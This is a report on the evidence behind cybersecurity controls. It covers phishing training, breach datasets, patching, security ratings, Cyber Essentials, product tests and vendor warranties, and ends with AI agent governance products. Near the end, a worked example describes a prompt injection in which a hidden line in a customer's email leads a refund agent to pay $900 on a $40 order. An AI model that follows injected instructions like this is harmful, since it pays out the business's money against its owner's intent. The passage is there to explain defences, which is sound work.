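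Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, also found signs that the design of the page matters. They analysed 17 campaigns among 19,341 university employees. Those who clicked on one fake email, and so saw the training page, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for them, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the page raised the click rate by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This increase largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails. But each campaign had its own email and page, and the university didn't assign either at random, so it is hard to separate the effect of the page from that of the email.

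Training may be especially helpful with the emails that matter most. At UC San Diego Health, 3.4% of the control group clicked on a warning about their login account, compared with about 1.1% of the trained groups. Rozema and Davis found signs that training helped more with hard emails than with easy ones. They dismiss this as statistically insignificant, although the p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Only about 170 people in their control group would have received a hard email, so the finding needs to be tested in a larger trial.

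Some evidence for training is weaker than it looks. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long study of more than 1,300 employees, the rate of successful compromises fell by half with continuous training. The researchers divided staff into 30 random groups, but they did so to stop colleagues from warning each other about the tests. Their baseline was a round of test emails in January, before the training began, and nobody received the same email twice. Since one email can attract fifteen times as many clicks as another, changing the emails could halve the rate without any training.

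The 15-month trial also tested a technical alternative, a warning that the email program displayed above the fake emails for two-thirds of the participants. Those who saw a short warning fell for 998 emails and those who saw a detailed one fell for 893, compared with 2,994 in the equally large group without warnings, a reduction of at least two-thirds. But the company put these warnings only on its own test emails, so staff may have learned that a warning meant a test. The warnings would probably work less well if they also appeared on genuine messages.

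Even a training programme that reduces clicks as much as the one at UC San Diego Health would rarely stop a phishing campaign from getting into a firm. If 20 people receive the same email and each decides independently, such training lowers the chance that at least one clicks from 95% to 92%. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest that organisations with limited money look first at hardware MFA, such as security keys, and at password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. Both can protect the password or the account even after someone clicks.

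## Patching and exposed systems: breach datasets, outside scans and the review that pools the studies

MFA and phishing training do little against an attacker who exploits a flaw in a firm's software. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), such flaws were the most common way in, accounting for 31% of breaches, excluding those caused by staff errors and misuse. Stolen credentials, previously the most common, accounted for 13%. The obvious defences are to patch quickly and to expose fewer systems to attackers.

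### Where breach records come from

Verizon, an American telecoms company, collects cases for its breach report from almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers. It adds publicly disclosed incidents and bulk data on extortion campaigns and ransomware gangs. Its analysts convert each case to a common format and drop most of those with too little detail. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches.

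The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) relies on public records. Its main source is a commercial database of more than 150,000 incidents, which the data company Zywave compiled from breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and freedom of information requests.

Each kind of source misses different incidents. Legal notices leave out incidents that no disclosure law covers, and they can arrive months late. Investigators' files contain only attacks that someone noticed and asked them to examine. Journalists concentrate on the most damaging incidents. Among 2024 incidents with a known loss, Cyentia found a median loss of $950,000 in its public records but $28.5 million in Feedly, a service that gathers media coverage. A vendor that used the Feedly figure to calculate what its product saves would exaggerate the savings thirtyfold.

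The way cases enter a dataset also distorts the share of each type of attack. Verizon found ransomware in 48% of breaches, but acknowledges that it may be overrepresented because samples are so easy to find. If a ransomware breach were five times as likely as any other breach to enter the dataset, the true share would be about 16%. Verizon's margin of error of less than one percentage point accounts for chance but not for this bias.

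The dataset includes only victims, so the 48% isn't a firm's risk of ransomware either. Cyentia publishes a yearly probability of an incident, 9.3% for a typical firm in 2024, but calculates it only for firms already in the incident database, which excludes those that have never had a public incident. Coalition's policyholders, who include many such firms, made 1.54 insurance claims per 100 policies in 2025.

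The two datasets differ on how attackers get in. In Cyentia's 2024 data, the most common entry methods were stolen or misused accounts (46%), exploited flaws in internet-facing applications (34%) and phishing (28%). Much of the difference arises because Verizon assigns each breach to the first step it can identify, while Cyentia counts every entry method it finds in an incident. When Verizon counts stolen credentials at any stage of a breach, their share rises from 13% to 39%. The 13% would have been 16% if Verizon had not added a category this year for attackers who talk staff into helping them.

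Even so, the new category can't explain why the share of breaches involving exploited flaws rose from 20% to 31% in a year in Verizon's data. The bulk data may explain some of the rise, since a gang that uses one flaw against hundreds of firms adds hundreds of breaches to it. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware, found the opposite trend, with exploited flaws no longer the most common root cause after three years in first place.

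Both datasets include only firms that had incidents, so they can't show whether victims patched more slowly than other firms. Outside scans cover both groups, which makes that comparison possible.

### What a scan from outside predicts

A scanning company tries to connect to internet addresses, records the responses, and works out which firm each address belongs to. It can see open ports (numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections), some software versions and some encryption settings. Sensors elsewhere on the internet pick up traffic from infected machines. Rating firms such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard can combine these observations into a security score without the rated firm's cooperation.

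A scan can't detect whether laptops have EDR or whether backups work. Questionnaires can cover both, but the answers are less reliable. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour describe this as a choice between good data on part of the network and poor data on all of it.

Nagle, Ransbotham and Westerman (2017), in *The Effects of Security Management on Security Events*, used outside data on 480 of the Fortune 500 over 294 days. For each day, they counted each firm's open ports with known weaknesses and recorded four signs of trouble: contact with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possible exploitation, suspicious outgoing traffic and malware. Daily data let them compare each firm with itself on other days, which removes the influence of anything that stayed the same, such as its industry.

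The estimates that compare each firm with itself imply that when a firm's open ports doubled, the odds of a sign of trouble that day were about 19% higher. The figure is about 55% without that comparison. Much of the raw association therefore came from lasting differences between firms, which Marsh's comparisons of clients don't remove. The link was clear for three of the four signs, but malware events, the fourth, were probably too rare to show whether a link existed.

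Even this design doesn't establish cause. A firm that buys another company gains both open ports and infected computers, and some malware opens ports itself. The events are also a poor measure of losses, because the sensors recorded about 113,000 of them on an average day and most presumably cost the firms nothing.

Overall ratings also predict more serious incidents. Caro Rincon and Ordóñez (2023), in *The impact of cyber security management practices*, a study for Moody's Analytics, compared Bitsight's ratings with publicly disclosed incidents at 2,571 listed companies. The worst-rated fifth had 2.6 times the incident rate of the best-rated fifth. Given one company that had an incident and one that didn't, their statistical model assigns the higher risk to the company that had the incident about 80% of the time. But the model also uses size and industry, so the 80% doesn't show how much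 the rating contributes.

The evidence on patching comes mostly from studies of insurance claims, which Woods and Seymour summarise. BitSight and Marsh (2022) found that patching speed was the second-best predictor of a claim, behind BitSight's overall score, which includes patching speed. SecurityScorecard and Marsh also ranked it second. Gallagher Re (2022), a reinsurance broker, found that patching speed was the best technical predictor, though a firm's revenue predicted claims better.

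In Coalition's 2023 report, firms with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make an insurance claim. Firms running software its manufacturer no longer supports were 3.69 times as likely to make one, the largest effect in that report. Such software gets no more patches, so it could plausibly raise the risk directly, though general neglect of IT probably accounts for part of the difference.

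Caro Rincon and Ordóñez, however, found no consistent trend between Bitsight's grade for patching and the share of companies with an incident, although they did find one for botnet infections and insecure systems. The results may differ because this study counted publicly disclosed incidents at listed companies, while the study with Marsh used insurance claims. Still, the finding came from the same rating firm whose patching data had predicted those claims well.

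### How much of the risk is just size

A 2017 study of web hosting companies, also summarised by Woods and Seymour, examined why some hosts had more abuse on their networks, such as phishing sites, than others. The number of internet addresses and domains a host managed explained 71% of the variation. Tens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

Security could still matter despite that result, because the study sought to explain the amount of abuse, which grows with the number of sites. Suppose one host has a million domains and 2,000 phishing sites, and another has a thousand domains and four phishing sites. The small host's rate is twice as high, but size would explain nearly all of the difference in the number of phishing sites, even if better security could halve the small host's problem.

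Size similarly affects Cyentia's figures. Companies with more than $100 billion in revenue have roughly 620 times as many incidents as expected for their number. They have more computers, staff and suppliers, and more of their incidents become public.

### How Woods and Seymour ranked the controls

Woods and Seymour set out to rank controls by effectiveness for policymakers. From their 18 studies, eleven of them from industry, they extracted 128 variables, each with a figure for its link to incidents or their cost. The studies measured different outcomes in different ways, so they couldn't average these figures the way medical reviews often do. They grouped similar controls and looked for those that repeatedly ranked near the top across studies.

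Reducing the attack surface came first and patching speed second. MFA, monitoring and tighter user account management were also associated with fewer incidents. Woods and Seymour found no "silver bullet" among security products, "not even MFA", and almost no studies that could distinguish one product from its competitors. The clearest findings about named products concerned VPNs and email services, which the review treats as IT infrastructure.

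Patching and attack surface management rank highest, which supports the review's conclusion that implementation matters more than ownership. Administrators have to keep up both routines, and buying a product does not accomplish either one by itself. Similarly, in Arete and Cyentia's study of ransomware victims, those with backups were as likely to pay the ransom as those without, but those able to recover paid less often than those that were not (65% against 84%).

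More recent case files seem to support this conclusion. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026), misconfigurations or gaps in security coverage materially helped the intruder in more than 90% of incidents. But most firms that weren't broken into probably have the same gaps, and the report gives no figure for those firms.

Attack surface's ranking as the strongest predictor is less certain than it looks. The category combines closing ports, hiding software versions, simplifying systems and Marsh's hardening result, which depended on the 4% of clients without hardening. It also includes size, which Woods and Seymour call "irreducible" attack surface. Their case for the ranking relies partly on the 71% in the hosting study, but a firm can't buy a product that reduces its size. The evidence is weaker for the parts of attack surface that a firm can reduce.

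The studies of patching are more alike, but they are not fully independent. Three of them involve Marsh, so they may share many clients and insurance claims. Anything unusual about those clients would then skew all three results in the same way.

### The limits of the ranking

Woods and Seymour acknowledge that few of the 18 studies were designed to test causation. They also describe a "searchlight effect", in which researchers study what they can measure easily. Scans made internet-facing systems easy to study, so there are many results on those systems and few on controls inside the network. A control may rank low only because nobody has tested it properly. In defence of the scans, Woods and Seymour point out that an outside attacker sees the same systems.

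The industry studies were not academically peer reviewed, and a vendor is unlikely to publish evidence that its own product fails. Woods and Seymour find it reassuring that the results nevertheless favour routines that are hard to sell. They compare this to a healthcare industry that recommends fresh air and exercise over expensive treatments.

This defence is convincing for makers of firewalls and antivirus software, but less convincing for the companies that supplied the scans. Bitsight and SecurityScorecard sell ratings based on what they can see from outside, so they benefit if open ports and slow patching predict losses. Woods also works for Coalition, the insurer behind the 3.69 figure. The article declares no potential conflict of interest.

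The ranking also works better for the chance of an incident than for its cost. IBM's 2023 study of breach costs, one of the 18, linked the largest savings to secure software development, followed by staff training and a tested response plan. It associated moving to the cloud with more expensive breaches, whereas two insurers found fewer claims among firms with cloud email.

### Is fast patching a cause or a symptom?

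In 2021, Woods and Böhme asked which security interventions effectively reduce harm, and judged that an answer was "unavailable based on current evidence". They relied on academic studies, which were based on the limited number of publicly reported incidents. Woods and Seymour give three reasons for their more hopeful conclusion. They included industry reports with loss data, looked for rankings that recurred instead of one definitive study, and had three more years of research to draw on.

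But a ranking of predictors doesn't fully answer the 2021 question. Woods and Böhme treat a firm's security as a quality that no one can measure directly, and measurements such as patching speed as signs of it. Fast patching might then predict fewer insurance claims mainly because it is a sign of a competent IT team. One result fits this view. Overall ratings tend to predict incidents better than any single measurement, as one would expect if each measurement is a partial sign of the same quality.

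Patching must have some direct effect too, because an attacker can't exploit a flaw that no longer exists. Woods and Seymour rely on this reasoning when they argue that a correlation backed by technical understanding is a reliable guide. This is a good reason to patch early and close unused services, both of which cost little compared with most security products. But a firm can't use it to estimate how many incidents it will avoid, and none of the studies in the review supports a confident estimate.

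### Does the ranking hold in 2026?

Woods and Seymour collected their industry sources in 2023, when firms usually had more time to react to a new flaw. Attackers can now compromise systems within hours instead of months, according to *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), a summary by ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. Firms, meanwhile, have become slower to react. Verizon tracked how they dealt with flaws that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, lists as already exploited by attackers.

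| Flaws on CISA's list | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to patch at the median organisation | 11 | 16 |
| Share that organisations fixed completely | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a complete fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of detected cases still open after four weeks | 27% | 35% |

The main reason seems to be the amount of work. The scanning data behind the last row contain 527 million cases for 2025, up from 296 million a year earlier, across a similar number of organisations. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* also describes reports of flaws multiplying while the capacity to fix them stagnates.

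Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploited flaws more on slow patching than on AI, though they expect new AI models to add to the rise, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Their data end in October 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, as Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* points out. Incidents among Marsh's clients more than doubled between May and October 2026, which is a more recent indication of what AI has changed.

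Faster attacks could make patching speed more or less important, depending on how attackers behave. The next table compares how many days two firms remain open to attack if both start patching when the flaw becomes public. One firm patches within a week, and the other takes Verizon's median of 43 days.

| Attacks begin after | Firm that patches in 7 days | Firm that patches in 43 days |
|---|---|---|
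| 60 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| 30 days | 0 days | 13 days |
| 7 days | 0 days | 36 days |
| 1 day | 6 days | 42 days |

When attacks begin after a day, the fast firm is exposed too, but for only a seventh as long as the slow one. If attacks are spread evenly over the following weeks, fast patching still prevents most of them. If attackers use AI to find and break into every vulnerable system on the first day, both firms are hit and a one-week target achieves almost nothing. Few firms could respond by patching much faster. In each of the four years Verizon compared, 60% to 70% of cases were still open a week after detection.

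Fast patching doesn't help against a flaw that attackers find first. An analysis cited by Verizon found that attackers had used 29% of the listed flaws before their public disclosure in 2025. A firm can still protect itself by making the system unreachable from the internet, because outsiders then can't exploit even its unknown flaws. Faster attacks therefore strengthen the case for putting attack surface first, although no study has yet repeated the ranking with 2026 data.

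Patching old flaws remains worthwhile even though attacks on new ones have become faster. Verizon found signs of recent attacks on 991 of the flaws on CISA's list. Nearly half of these were under attack almost every day, and four-fifths of that group dated from before 2024, so firms had had about two years to fix them.

A firm that can't fix everything can start with the flaws that attackers have used most recently. In Verizon's model, which covers six years of attacks on about 1,000 flaws, the chance that attackers return to a flaw falls by roughly half at 30 days after the last attack. It halves again at 90 days and once more at about nine months. Verizon warns that this pattern may not last. It depends on attackers being able to work on only so many flaws at a time, and AI could remove that limit.

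## Certificates, product tests and warranties as signs of quality

Few studies distinguish one security product from its competitors, so a buyer choosing between two EDR products has to rely on indirect signs of quality, such as a certificate, a laboratory score or a vendor's promise to pay after a breach.

### How bad products drive out good ones

George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) why such signs matter. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a lemon, or bad car, but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars that look alike sell at the same price. Ross Anderson applied the argument to security in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). He wrote that buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones might as well buy a $10 antivirus program as a better one for $20.

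Suppose an unprotected firm loses $1,200 a year to attacks on average. A good product cuts this to $200 and costs its vendor $700 per customer. A bad product cuts it only to $1,000 and costs $100. The good product is worth $1,000 to a buyer and the bad one $200. If half the products are good and buyers can't tell which, they will pay $600 at most. The good vendor can't cover its costs at that price and leaves the market. Only bad products remain, and the price falls to $200, even though buyers would have paid up to $1,000 for a good product that costs $700 to provide.

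Good and bad products can sell side by side only if at least 62.5% of them are good, which keeps their average value at $700 or more. Even then, a good vendor that quietly lowers its quality can save $600 per customer without lowering its price.

Professionals also find quality hard to judge. Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021), in *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, asked 30 practitioners to rate 20 types of control. A majority rated every type effective, and no more than seven people put any one type in their top three. Judging which of two brands of the same control is better is presumably even harder.

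Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licensing as possible remedies. Michael Spence added in 1973 that a signal separates good sellers from bad ones only if it is harder or more expensive for the bad ones to send. Ian Grigg argued in *The Market for Silver Bullets* (2008) that security vendors, like their buyers, often don't know how good the products are. If he is right, even an honest vendor can tell buyers little about quality.

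### Where the 92% comes from

Cyber Essentials is a British government certificate for organisations that have basic controls in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, user accounts, malware protection and software updates. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and an assessor reviews the answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests of the organisation's systems. The scheme issued 46,245 basic and 15,185 Plus certificates in the year to June 2026, according to *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026).

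The government's main evidence for Cyber Essentials is that certified organisations make 92% fewer insurance claims. The figure appeared in September 2024 in *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*, published by IASME, the company that runs the scheme. In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a blog post for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Anne W attributes it to the provider of the free insurance that comes with a certificate. In his October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the minister responsible, Clark, cited it as proof that the scheme improves security. Earlier versions of the figure were lower.

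| Published | Fewer insurance claims | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 60% (small and medium firms) | Not stated |
| 2023 | 80% | Organisations with the same policy but no certificate |
| 2024 | 92% | Organisations without a certificate |

The 60% comes from the NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022). DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) gives the comparison group for the 80%, and the 92% probably uses the same one. None of these sources gives the number of policies or mentions an adjustment for size or industry. Taken literally, the three figures mean that certified organisations' relative risk fell from 0.40 to 0.08 in two years. The scheme's five control areas stayed the same, so a change in the data or in who was insured seems a more likely explanation than a fivefold improvement in protection.

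The free policy covers British organisations with a turnover under £20 million and pays up to £25,000, according to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*. Organisations that hold the same policy without a certificate presumably bought it, perhaps because they expected trouble. Certified firms may forget they have free cover, or claim on a larger policy instead, which some of those interviewed for the evaluation had. If certified firms were already half as likely as the others to have an incident, and claimed for only a third of their losses with this insurer, a certificate that cut incidents by 52% would produce the 92% figure.

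The figure could still help a company choose a supplier, even though it isn't an effect size. Like an insurer setting a premium, the company needs to know which suppliers are safer, not why. Confounding doesn't matter for that purpose, but the missing claims are still a problem.

### What the evaluation and the 98.5% measure

DSIT's evaluation relied mainly on surveys of 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. It didn't try to count successful attacks, because they are infrequent and organisations are reluctant to disclose them. Of the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But the organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own security, which the evaluation attributes to overconfidence. Holders also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway,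 in which case certification itself changed little.

Clark also said that organisations which require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In the evaluation, 8% of holders had noticed such a drop since they began using the scheme to manage suppliers, 35% had not, and 57% couldn't tell. IASME cites the wealth manager St James's Place, which reported about 80% fewer incidents after it required Plus across its network of advisers. That is one firm's before-and-after comparison, and other changes may have contributed.

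The other figure often quoted for the scheme, 98.5%, comes from Such and colleagues' 2019 paper exercise with four invented firms. It is the share of 137 relevant vulnerabilities that the controls mitigated at least partly. They fully mitigated only 69% and partly mitigated another 29%. Measuring the controls' effect on incidents would require comparing firms with and without them. An attacker needs only one vulnerability that works. If a firm has ten, and the controls independently have a 69% chance of fully mitigating each, the chance that they fully mitigate all ten is about 2%.

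The baseline is also unrealistic, because few real firms have no controls. In an earlier study by the same group, the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities and an organisation without them mitigated none. In the government's 2023 breaches survey, a fifth of businesses said they had controls in all five areas, far more than held a certificate.

### A better test of the certificate, and the case for it anyway

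A certificate is most informative when a careless firm can't get one. Anderson warned that vendors who pay for their own evaluation will look for the most lenient evaluator. Cyber Essentials applicants can choose among more than 340 certification bodies, although IASME trains and licenses them. Benjamin Edelman found that websites with the TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Independent tests and strict rules, such as the automatic fails described in *Avoiding the auto-fail under cyber essentials' new rules* (Kehoe, 2026), make it less likely that a careless firm will be certified. The insurer could check whether such strictness matters by publishing separate claim rates for basic Cyber Essentials and Cyber Essentials Plus.

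A randomised trial would show whether certification prevents incidents, and it needn't be large. If uncertified firms make 1.5 insurance claims per 100 a year and certification really cuts that by 92%, the trial would need only about 660 firms in each group, using the formula in the first section. If certification halves claims, it would need about 3,100. The government paid for 311 organisations to get Plus certificates in 2023/24. In November 2026 it announced free certification for some suppliers of large companies and a 75% discount for other small and medium firms, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). The government could allocate free places by lottery and give both groups the same insurance. The designers of any new certificate, including one for AI agents, could do this from the start.

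Even without such evidence, the certificate may raise minimum standards. *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* (Hinton, 2026) reports an NCSC finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations came through four familiar routes, including phishing and public-facing applications. Basic controls address much of this, though the figure doesn't show how many victims lacked them. The assessment can also expose faults. The IT manager of Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, told the evaluators that the Plus assessment had found problems the firm could then fix. Of 53 organisations certified only to ISO 27001, a broader international standard, 42% said they met just some of the Cyber Essentials controls.

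Woods and Seymour are sceptical of this argument. They expect policies that mandate specific controls to have little effect, because so much depends on how a firm implements the controls. A firm can also meet the requirements on paper without changing its routines, as the symbolic adopters in the hospital study did. Independent testing partly addresses this objection, but three-quarters of certificates are at the basic level.

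The scheme's limited reach is a bigger problem. It has certified about 31% of large British businesses but only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff, and nearly three-quarters of last year's basic certificates were renewals. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* contrasted the official celebrations in 2024 with record numbers of cyberattacks, but so few organisations are certified that national attack figures would be much the same whether or not the certificate works.

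### How MITRE and the antivirus laboratories test

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's staff re-enact a known hacking group's methods step by step on a network where each vendor has installed its product. They record whether the product detected each step and how much detail it gave, from raw data to an alert that names the technique. They test separately whether the product blocks attacks.

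MITRE doesn't rank the products or give them an overall score, so vendors do it themselves. After the 2023 round, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cynet all advertised results of 100%. For example, one product might record raw data on all 100 steps of an attack but raise alerts on only 60, while another raises alerts on 85 and misses the other 15. The first vendor can truthfully advertise "100% visibility", and the second can advertise 25 more alerts. MITRE didn't count false alarms until 2024, so before then a product that raised an alert for everything would have beaten both.

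The conditions also favour the vendors, because their own engineers configure the products and they can prepare for the test. MITRE's technology chief, Charles Clancy, sees this as a benefit because it leads vendors to improve their products. But a customer with an ordinary IT team and an unexpected attacker may get a worse result.

Antivirus laboratories such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives expose identical computers to hundreds of recent malicious files and web pages. They count the infections, then run harmless programs to count false alarms. Many products block more than 98% of the samples, so the differences are often too small to show which product is better. If one product misses two of 400 samples and another misses six, they score 99.5% and 98.5%, but two equally good products would differ by at least that much about 29% of the time by chance.

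Criminals can choose malware that antivirus programs miss. Until 2017 a service called Scan4You let them check new files against dozens of these programs without alerting the vendors. The version of a product that is tested may also differ from the one customers use. In 2015 three testing organisations withdrew their awards from the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360 because it had sent them a version that relied on a competitor's detection engine, while that engine was switched off by default in the version for customers.

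### Why large vendors left MITRE's 2025 round

The number of vendors in MITRE's main evaluation fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025 (Poireault, 2026, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*). Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks publicly withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they preferred to put the resources into their own products and customers. Clancy conceded that MITRE may have made the test too hard.

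Another likely reason is that a vendor already advertising 100% has little to gain from a harder test. Buyers can infer little about Palo Alto Networks' quality from its absence, because it left after strong results and famous vendors can sell without the test. In theory, a vendor's absence should be a bad sign, since a vendor with a good product would want to show it. The withdrawals mainly hurt buyers, who can no longer compare the remaining 11 vendors with some of the market leaders.

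Palo Alto Networks has since joined CrowdStrike, Sophos and others in PIVOT, a new test by the London laboratory SE Labs, with results due in January 2027. SE Labs follows each attack from start to finish and separates products that stopped it early from those that detected it but let the intruder continue. That distinction is closer to what a buyer needs than a count of detected steps. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence before publication. SE Labs also shows vendors their products' gaps in advance, which helps them fix those gaps. But if vendors could withdraw at that point, the published results would make the remaining products look better than they are.

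In *The times, they are a-changing*, a post for the security vendor Cisco, Liles (2026) argues for continuous independent tests in realistic customer environments that measure how quickly a product contains an attack. It would also help if testers used default settings and did not announce attacks in advance. An insurer could check whether test scores predict losses by comparing them with the ransomware rates of customers using each product. Until someone does this, tests are more useful for identifying very weak products than for ranking good ones. They can still raise the minimum standard if vendors fix the problems testers find.

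Some licence terms forbid customers to publish test results without the vendor's consent. Lawyers call these DeWitt clauses, after a database researcher whose benchmark embarrassed Oracle in the 1980s. Network Associates, which then owned McAfee, invoked such a clause after a magazine published a critical review of its firewall, and in 2003 a New York court ruled against the clause. In 2017 CrowdStrike sued the testing company NSS Labs to stop it from publishing results, arguing in part that the test breached CrowdStrike's licence terms. The judge let NSS Labs publish, but in a 2019 settlement NSS Labs retracted the results and said that its test had been incomplete and the product wrongly configured.

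Vendors therefore have some reason to fear bad tests. But where they can veto publication, buyers will mostly see favourable results. Before running a trial, a buyer can ask the vendor to remove the veto clause from the contract.

### Would a bad vendor offer the same warranty?

Some vendors promise to pay if their product fails. SentinelOne introduced a ransomware warranty in 2016 that paid $1,000 per affected computer, up to $1 million per customer. Sophos has offered the same limits with its top MDR service, and CrowdStrike has offered up to $1 million towards the cost of responding to a breach. At $1,000 per computer, a firm with 100 computers can get at most $100,000, less than half of At-Bay's average insurance claim.

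The next table shows what each vendor in the invented market would earn per customer if buyers took a warranty as proof of a good product and paid what a good product is worth to them.

| | Good vendor | Bad vendor |
|---|---|---|
| No warranty, buyers know the quality | $300 | $100 |
| Warranty repays all losses | $300 | $100 |
| Warranty repays a tenth of losses | $300 | $820 |

If the warranty repaid all losses, buyers would pay $1,200, because they would have no losses left. The bad vendor would pay out $1,000 and spend $100 on the product, so it would gain nothing by pretending to be good. If the warranty repaid only a tenth of losses, buyers would pay $1,020 and the bad vendor would pay out only $100, so it would gain by offering the same warranty as the good vendor.

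Conditions can make a warranty worth much less than it appears. Vendors typically require the customer to run the product on every affected computer with blocking switched on, install updates and report the attack promptly. Many warranties cover only certain kinds of attack or cost, and they tend not to cover damage caused by the product itself. After a faulty CrowdStrike update caused widespread outages in 2024, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions.

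Vendors don't routinely publish how many customers have claimed on a warranty or how much they received. Even a record of no payouts could mean either that no customer had a breach or that no breach met the conditions. Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore asked in the title of a 2020 article whether cyber warranties are a "market fix or marketing trick". To answer that question for a particular product, a vendor would have to publish the number of customers covered, the number of claims, the amounts paid and the reason for each refusal.

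Vendors need to attach some conditions to their warranties, because a customer whose losses are fully covered has less reason to be careful, and no product can protect a computer that doesn't run it. The conditions may even help customers more than the payout, since Marsh's 2025 study linked full deployment and blocking mode to fewer breaches.

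## What AI agent governance products do

Many agent governance products do several jobs, from listing agents to blocking their actions, and buyers often can't tell which from the name. They therefore have to identify the jobs a product does before asking whether it works.

### Who sells them

Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a guide for IT executives, lists 46 vendors and product families. They include security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), and business software makers such as Salesforce and SAP. Google and Microsoft develop AI models and sell products to control them. Smaller specialists include Credo AI, which focuses on compliance, and Zenity, which focuses on agent security.

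Larger firms are buying the specialists. In December 2026 F5, which sells network management and security software, agreed to pay about $700 million for Zenity (Deutscher, 2026, *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*). F5 expects Zenity to add only $20 million to its revenue this financial year, so the price mostly reflects hopes of growth. In October Omada, which sells software for managing user accounts, bought EmpowerID to authorise agents while they work (Lagonsin, 2026). CrowdStrike's $43.9 billion deal for Zscaler in November is mainly about network security, but CrowdStrike also wants a larger role in securing agents, according to Otto (2026). A new owner may change the product or merge it with another, and earlier test results may then no longer apply.

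The research firm Gartner (2026) estimated in August that firms would spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026, 83% more than in 2025. This includes $275 million for "AI governance platforms" and $251 million for "AI gateways", while nearly half falls under "other". The estimate covers all kinds of AI, so it doesn't show how much firms spend on controlling agents. It is also uncertain, since in February Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) put 2026 spending on AI governance at $492 million. The August figure of $275 million is 44% lower. Gartner doesn't explain the difference, which may come from a change of definition.

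Gartner's two categories, AI governance platforms and guardian agents, give only a rough idea of what a product does, and a buyer can't tell from either name whether it can stop an action. AI governance platforms help organisations comply with regulations and their own policies, according to the definition quoted by the vendor Trustible (2026). Guardian agents are AI systems that supervise other AI. Gartner (2025) divides them into reviewers, which check content; monitors, which track actions; and protectors, which can change or block actions. The categories overlap because some governance platforms now include guardian agents. In February 2026 most guardian agents were still prototypes or pilots, according to an article in The Hacker News (2026) by the vendor Orchid Security.

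### Preventing, estimating and recording

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and pays refunds through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs that name the tool and the values to use, such as the amount. A customer with a $40 order sends an email with a hidden line that tells the agent to refund $900. The agent's model receives the hidden line and the rest of the email as one text, and may follow the line as if the shop had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

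Some parts of a governance product can make the refund impossible, regardless of the model's output. Others estimate whether the refund is harmful, and can be wrong. The rest only record what happened, which helps the shop afterwards but doesn't stop the payment.

| Part | Input | Decision | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Registrations and scans | Which agents exist and who owns them | List of agents | Records |
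| Identities and permissions | The agent's login and access rights | Whether the agent may use a system at all | Access or refusal | Prevents |
| Gateway with written rules | Each tool call | Whether the rules allow it | Call goes through or fails | Prevents |
| Guardrail | Text of messages or tool calls | How likely the text is to be harmful | Score, and a block above a threshold | Estimates |
| Logs and monitoring | The agent's steps | Whether anything looks wrong | Record and alerts, sometimes a stop | Records; a second model also estimates |
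| Human approval | Proposed action and its background | Whether to go ahead | Yes or no | Prevents the agent from acting alone; a person estimates |
| Compliance software | Policies, risk assessments and evidence | Whether they meet the requirements | Reports for managers and auditors | Records |

### Inventories and permissions

Microsoft has sold Agent 365, which includes an inventory, to businesses since May 2026. It costs $15 a month for each person who manages or uses agents, according to Microsoft (2026), so a firm with 200 such people would pay $36,000 a year. If preventing losses were its only benefit, Agent 365 would have to prevent one loss of $116,000, Coalition's average, about every three years to cover its price.

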